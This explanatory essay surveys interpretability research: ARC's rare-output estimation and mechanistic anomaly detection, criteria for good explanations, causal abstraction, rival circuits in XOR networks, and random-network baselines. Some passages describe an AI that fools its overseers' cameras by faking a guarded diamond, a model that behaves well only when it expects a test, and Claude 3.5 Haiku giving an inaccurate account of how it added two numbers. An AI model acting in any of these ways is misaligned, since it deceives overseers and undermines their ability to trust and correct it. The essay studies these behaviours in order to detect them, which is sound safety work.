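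Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular rare token in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for having searched. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and uses the distribution's tail to estimate the chance of the token. Importance sampling did better, but Hilton reported in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that the white-box methods, which use the model's internals, still beat ordinary sampling.

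Cumulants did much better in random networks. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer to output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it output 1. Their method used about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that much computation becomes useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695, because it usually finds none. The cumulant method's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000. It still beat the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

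If the estimate is good enough, developers could train a model to reduce it. This would reduce the chance of a disaster that had never occurred, whereas ordinary training can only correct mistakes in the training data. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used only such estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. In a large model, even a small error in the estimate could be much bigger than the probability developers care about. A researcher at ARC has named this among the objections that worry them most.

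### Good results for unusual reasons

The other intended use is to detect when a model gets a good result in an unusual way. ARC often uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond while people watch the diamond through cameras. The cameras normally show the diamond because it is there, but they would also show it if the system stole the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. Someone who saw only the camera images couldn't tell the difference, but the computation that led to those images would differ.

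Mechanistic anomaly detection would start with an explanation of why the cameras show the diamond during training. If the cameras later showed it for a reason that this explanation doesn't cover, a detector would raise an alarm, even if nobody could say what the new reason was. A label for the suspicious component, such as "deception", would be unnecessary. The Alignment Research Center would then train the model to minimise the average of

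$$\max\{C(M(x)),\; A(x)\}$$

where $C$ is 1 if the output looks catastrophic, and $A$ is 1 if it looks safe for an unusual reason. The model would do well only by being safe in the usual way.

No results yet show that this works. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has turned the hope into a precise conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", and that work on it is mostly on hold. A central difficulty is deciding which differences matter. A guard might take an unfamiliar but harmless route around the vault, and a detector that treated every new reason as suspicious would raise too many false alarms.

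### Facts that the weights can't explain

A researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 gives the ambitious version of this programme almost no chance of success, while people at ARC usually gave it 10 to 20%. The main objection is that a model learns many things about the world that have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its weights record that the two words go together, but they go together because a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model has to take such facts as given.

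But an explanation can't take every regularity in the data as given. Another regularity is that the model behaves well when people test it. An explanation that accepted this would miss the possibility that the model behaves well only because it expects a test. So the method needs a way to accept the first regularity and investigate the second, and the former researcher knows of no good proposal for how to do this.

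A method can also investigate too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. By most measures, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But a method that looked for such connections could use all its computation on physics the model never learned, and run out before it reached anything dangerous. Small networks like those in *AlgZoo* avoid this problem because their tasks are purely mathematical and everything about them can in principle be explained.

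One reply is that training already solves a similar problem. A language model has a limited number of weights, and it learns without being told which facts to memorise and which to derive from general rules, because doing so reduces the loss. Perhaps an explanation that developed alongside the model could make the same division. The former researcher answered that the two problems differ because a hidden plan may make no difference to the model's loss. The explanation would have to cover the plan while ignoring the many other details that make no difference either.

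A researcher at ARC first suggested that this could wait until there was a formal theory of heuristic explanations, then agreed that no realistic safety application could avoid it. They proposed working on both in parallel.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave a fuller answer to part of the objection. Analysing a chatbot's weights cannot reveal how often people ask it for homework help, so researchers have to measure that from data. ARC sees no danger in learning about the world from samples, because nothing has selected the world to look good to observers, as training does with a model. Only the model therefore needs mechanistic analysis. In the simplest case, researchers would use real inputs to estimate the distribution they come from, then calculate the model's average behaviour over that distribution. This explains how to combine data with a mechanistic estimate, but not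 which of a model's learned facts an explanation should take as given. ARC had spent little time on the details.

The weights may also be insufficient because they could be scrambled. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to follow the whole of training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This could be impractical for a company that builds its newest system by further training an older model, because nobody would have kept such a record for the older one. The former researcher thought that ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

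## What makes an explanation of a part a good one?

ARC would accept an explanation that no person can read if an algorithm can use it to estimate what a network does. Many interpretability researchers also want an explanation to describe the steps by which the network gets its result. An explanation can give the right result without describing those steps. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, which gives the right answer, 95, but isn't how it did the addition.

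Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. An explanation implies certain activations $s_i$ at each layer $i$, and the closer these are to the model's real activations $x_i$ on the inputs in question, the more explanatorily faithful it is. Claude's account of its addition is behaviourally faithful for this sum, but not explanatorily faithful.

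Faithfulness can't be the only standard, because a complete copy of the network would match every activation and explain very little. Faithfulness is also hard to apply to an explanation in words or symbols, which implies no particular activations until someone specifies how its terms correspond to parts of the network.

### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) opens with two groups of researchers who had explained how a network performs the same mathematical task. Both explanations seemed valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them.

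Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation valid only if it is about the model itself, refers to real things inside it, gives a step-by-step causal chain, and makes predictions that could turn out false. To choose between valid explanations, they propose a list of virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from several traditions in the philosophy of science.

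| Virtue | What it asks of an explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It makes the data already observed probable |
| Precision | It makes definite predictions that rule out many other results |
| Prior probability | It is plausible given what researchers already know |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for several observations together, beyond predicting each one alone |
| Unification | It would connect different possible observations in the same way |
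| Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | It involves few entities, or has a short description |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that nobody used in forming it |
| Falsifiability | Some clear test could refute it |
| Being hard to vary | No small change to it would improve the balance of accuracy and simplicity |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks |

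Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most of these virtues a mathematical definition. For an explanation $E$ and observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, co-explanation is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \times \dots \times P(x_n \mid E)}$$

Suppose an explanation implies that two neurons are always active together, on half of all texts. If both are active on the next text, the explanation gave that result a probability of 1/2. Predicting each neuron separately would have given it 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The explanation's probability is twice as high, so it scores one bit for connecting the two neurons.

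An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

$$\log_2 P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity in bits. Suppose someone rescues a failing explanation by adding an exception that takes 20 bits to state. If the exception makes the data only 32 times as probable, it gains 5 bits and costs 20, so it isn't worth adding. (ARC's surprise accounting makes a similar trade-off.)

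How we measure simplicity can change which explanation we prefer. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, an autoencoder can represent each shape with one of nine latents, such as "red circle", or with two latents, one for its colour and one for its form, each chosen from three. Counting active latents favours the first option, because each shape then needs one latent instead of two. But that advantage disappears if we count bits, because choosing one of nine shapes takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits, the same as choosing one of three colours and one of three forms. The nine directions also take longer to write down than the six. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that autoencoders trained to minimise description length avoid this kind of unwanted splitting.

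They also rated four methods, including clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuits. Clustering groups similar inputs or activations and lets a typical member stand for the rest. It does badly because it describes no causal steps. Sparse autoencoders do somewhat better, since their latents can form part of a causal explanation. But these explanations are easy to vary, because researchers can make the list of latents longer, or allow more of them to be active, without much justification. Circuits trace a behaviour through connected components and do give causal steps. However, researchers usually explain one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect.

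Compact proofs have the best ratings overall because they directly measure accuracy and simplicity, but they can only evaluate explanations that other methods have found. All these ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements of what each method encourages, so a method with a good rating can still produce a false explanation.

### Five things to measure

Barez and colleagues propose a more practical set of standards. They complain that researchers often report their best examples, leave out simple comparisons, and reward explanations that are persuasive but may not be faithful. Their survey recommends measuring five things:

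- Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's importance scores agree with the measured effects of intervening on components.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- Stability is whether the findings survive a new random starting point, different settings or a paraphrased input.
- Causal validity is whether the components are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it, and specific to it.
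- Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour or fix its mistakes.

For a set of components $S$, they define necessity and sufficiency as

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance without } S}{\text{normal performance}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{performance with only } S}{\text{normal performance}}$$

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, 60% without $S$, and 40% when everything except $S$ is replaced with reference values. The necessity of $S$ is then 0.25 and its sufficiency 0.5.

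Human interpretability can be measured just as directly, by how much an explanation improves people's predictions of the model's behaviour. If they predict correctly 70% of the time with the explanation and 55% without it, the improvement is 15 percentage points. Such studies are slow and expensive, and an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may be useless to a doctor. Barez and colleagues also admit that any threshold for success may be arbitrary.

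### Causal abstraction

None of these measurements tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The usual way to test this is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and must output yes if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair match, stores the answer in $B_1$, does the same for the second pair with $B_2$, and outputs yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. To claim that the network uses this algorithm, a researcher has to specify which activations correspond to $B_1$ and $B_2$.

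The claim then implies how the network should respond to interventions. If an input's first pair match but its second pair don't, the right answer is no. Suppose we replace the network's activations for $B_2$ with those from an input whose second pair do match. The algorithm would answer yes with $B_2$ changed in the same way, so the network should too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on which the network and the algorithm agree.

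Causal abstraction requires this agreement for every intervention in a chosen set. If $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, then for every intervention $i$,

$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i)$$

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that researchers could not match sets of neurons in a network trained on this task to the algorithm's variables. They succeeded after rotating the activations, which replaces individual neurons with directions. Rotation is a simple translation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require translations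 to be simple.

### When any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, the test is almost uninformative. If a network solves a task, any algorithm for that task counts as an abstraction of the network, given a few assumptions: the set of inputs is countable, every layer preserves the differences between inputs, every output is reachable from each layer, and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

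The reason is that a sufficiently complex translation can carry out the algorithm itself. Different inputs produce different activations, so the translation can identify the input from the activations, calculate what $B_2$ should be, and output that value as if the network had stored it. When a researcher changes $B_2$, the translation can look up activations that will make the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a translation from a limited number of examples.

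Their experiments showed that researchers sometimes can. They trained translations of varying complexity for Pythia language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the two names. With a complex translation, the algorithm matched models with random weights on 100% of test interventions, even though these models could not do the task. A linear translation came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

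On the task with two pairs, a complex translation reached over 80% in a small random network. In practice, not every algorithm fit. One that began by copying the first object stayed at around 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the translation still not being powerful enough. They see no principled way to decide how complex a translation should be allowed to be. A linear translation may miss variables that the network uses, while a more powerful one may find variables that the network doesn't use.

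### Which translations to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but think the right limit depends on what an explanation is for. If researchers care about only one precisely defined behaviour, they can learn from even a complicated translation how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. For that purpose, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say the network implements the algorithm. But researchers usually want to know what a system will do in new situations, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help with that.

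They illustrate the difference with a circuit that solves the two-pair task in an unusual way. One part records whether the first pair match, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part compares the second pair, but a translation can still supply the missing $B_2$, because the second pair match exactly when the two parts' values are equal. However, to change $B_1$ without disturbing $B_2$, a researcher would have to change the first part's value and also rewrite the second part's rule.

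Suppose a child has learned the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, then sees arrows pointing up or down for the first time. If the child has a general way of storing whether two things match, we would expect that method to work for arrows too. We have no reason to expect this of the contrived circuit. Geiger and colleagues therefore prefer translations that pick out variables in a form the system uses, since those are more likely to work on new inputs.

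In support of linear translations, Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables found with such translations helped predict when a language model would succeed on new versions of a task. For example, one task asks whether a price falls within a range, and a new version might give the price in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues also say that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained language model, although a small recurrent network can store a sequence this way. Linearity is therefore a reasonable default for language models, but other systems may need a different limit.

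New inputs are a strong test only if they differ in kind from the old ones. Sutter and colleagues measured their 100% match on examples they hadn't used to train the translation, but those examples had the same structure as the training ones.

### Two algorithms for the same XOR network

Even with simple translations, several algorithms may fit the same network. XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose a network computes it with four neurons, each of which is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds the first three, subtracts the fourth, and outputs "true" if the total is above 0.5.

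| $A$ | $B$ | $n_1$: only $A$ | $n_2$: only $B$ | $n_3$: at least one | $n_4$: both | $n_1+n_2+n_3-n_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher removes $n_3$ and $n_4$, the totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and every answer is still right. The researcher could conclude that the network checks for "$A$ without $B$, or $B$ without $A$". Another researcher could remove $n_1$ and $n_2$ instead, get the same totals, and conclude that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Both algorithms reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly and use two neurons, so we can't choose between them by counting neurons. Each pair of neurons has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.

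Interventions on the whole network show that it uses both methods at once, so neither explanation is complete. According to the first researcher, setting $n_1$ to 0 when $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0 should change the answer. It doesn't, because $n_3$ keeps the total at 1. Setting $n_3$ to 0 instead also leaves the total at 1, which contradicts the second researcher.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. When they read each neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. Starting instead from two algorithms for XOR, they found 159 mappings from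 algorithm to network that passed every interchange intervention.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer neurons were left over for duplicate methods. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

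These totals overstate how fundamentally the explanations differ. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas passed the intervention test. One is "at least one, and not both", and another is "neither both nor none". They use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high value counts as true or false, so many people would call them the same algorithm. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there are almost no new cases on which rival explanations could make different predictions. A language model has far more inputs to test, but also far more parts that could perform the same function.

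### Living with several explanations

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues conclude that explanations of networks are not identifiable by current standards, but they leave open whether this matters. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network predict its behaviour and help people control it, perhaps nobody needs to choose between them.

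That seems right when the explanations have the same implications for everything a person wants to do, but in the XOR example they don't. Someone who believed the network relied on $n_1$ and $n_2$ to compute XOR, and wanted to stop it, would remove those neurons and find that it still computed XOR. A developer who removed one circuit for a dangerous behaviour could likewise leave the behaviour intact.

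*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. If several explanations do equally well, it proposes that researchers report all of them instead of picking one. In the paper's example, two neurons both copy an input, and either is enough to produce the output. If researchers prefer the smaller explanation, there is a tie between two explanations that each use one neuron. They can break the tie by asking what happens when they set each neuron to a chosen value, because only the explanation that includes both neurons predicts every result.

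Adding questions can only narrow the set of explanations that answer all of them perfectly. But the example is easy because its designers knew about both routes. In a large network, different routes may operate on different texts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would tell them apart. This also limits explanatory faithfulness as a goal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation to match, but even if they are right, researchers may lack the evidence to identify it among their candidates.

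### Dead salmon and random networks

Before choosing between explanations, researchers should check that their method doesn't produce equally good ones where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

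For a neural network, the equivalent of the salmon is a network with the same design and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on $B$ such networks and counting how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 out of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get $p$ below the usual threshold of 0.05, if none of them does as well as the trained one. Sutter and colleagues' perfect match would fail completely, because $p$ is 1 if every random network also scores 100%.

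The paper applied this test to probes. In BERT, probes at every layer predicted whether a film review was positive or negative much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes in random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes at the middle layers did significantly better than those in random networks.

As with the labels for autoencoder latents, probes can do well on random networks because these networks still turn different words into different activations. The probes' success is therefore no evidence that training built sentiment information into BERT's layers, although the layers may still contain it.

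The comparison therefore has to fit the claim. Probes were used on Pythia-160m's activations to predict where places are from their names. Before the first layer, the activations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Keeping this starting point and randomising only the later layers reduced the figure to about 38% by the end. The trained layers did clearly better, which supports the claim that they add to the model's information about location, or at least keep it easier to read.

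An incomplete explanation can still pass this kind of test. Both explanations of the XOR network could easily beat random networks, but both would be incomplete.

### Which criteria need a label?

Most of these standards can apply to a component that nobody can label.

| Criterion | What researchers compare | Does the component need a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural faithfulness | Outputs of the explanation and the network | No |
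| Causal abstraction | Results of matching interventions | No, but the algorithm needs defined variables |
| Necessity and sufficiency | Performance with and without the component | No |
| Stability | Results of repeated analyses | No |
| Simplicity | Number of entities or length of description | No |
| Fruitfulness | Predictions and results on new data | No, if the predictions are definite |
| Comparison with random networks | The same score for trained and random networks | Only if the score is for a label |
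| Human interpretability | People's predictions with and without the explanation | Not always, but people must be able to use the explanation |

The causal abstraction test depends on which values each of the algorithm's variables can take and how it affects the others. Researchers usually give the variables names such as "same shape", but the test works just as well if they call them 1 and 2. A variable like Smith's loop counter could therefore pass even though it matches nothing in the text.

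The explanation of latent 14325 is also good, although it doesn't say what the latent stands for. Its causal steps have passed a test by intervention, and people can use it to predict what will happen when they turn the latent up. They can understand the explanation even if the latent itself has no content they can understand.

### Explanations that nobody can grasp

The hardest case is an explanation that meets every criterion except the last. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss an extreme version, which they call the straightforward explanation: a complete record of every calculation the network performs on an input. It refers to real parts of the network, gives every causal step, is perfectly accurate and even proves that the network produces the output it does. They consider it valid but not good, because it compresses nothing, predicts nothing new and treats every input separately.

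Compression alone wouldn't fix this. A compressed computer file is shorter than the original but usually harder to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore say an explanation must compress its subject in a way that helps people understand it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that people can keep track of only a handful of interacting parts, so a longer explanation may be correct but give no insight. Geiger and colleagues say a good explanation suits the interests and limitations of the people who use it.

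On these views, how good an explanation is depends partly on its audience, but its correctness does not. If the unreadable explanations that ARC hopes to build are correct, it seems reasonable to call them explanations. But they would not explain the network to anyone unless Explanatory Optimism is right and someone could eventually restate them in a form people can follow.

The distinction affects what a person has reason to believe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast an explanation with the word of an oracle, which people can trust only for outside reasons, such as its record of being right. Someone who receives an estimate from an unreadable explanation is in much the same position. They may have excellent reasons to trust the estimate, such as a proof that the method works or many successful tests, but they couldn't find a mistake by reading the explanation.
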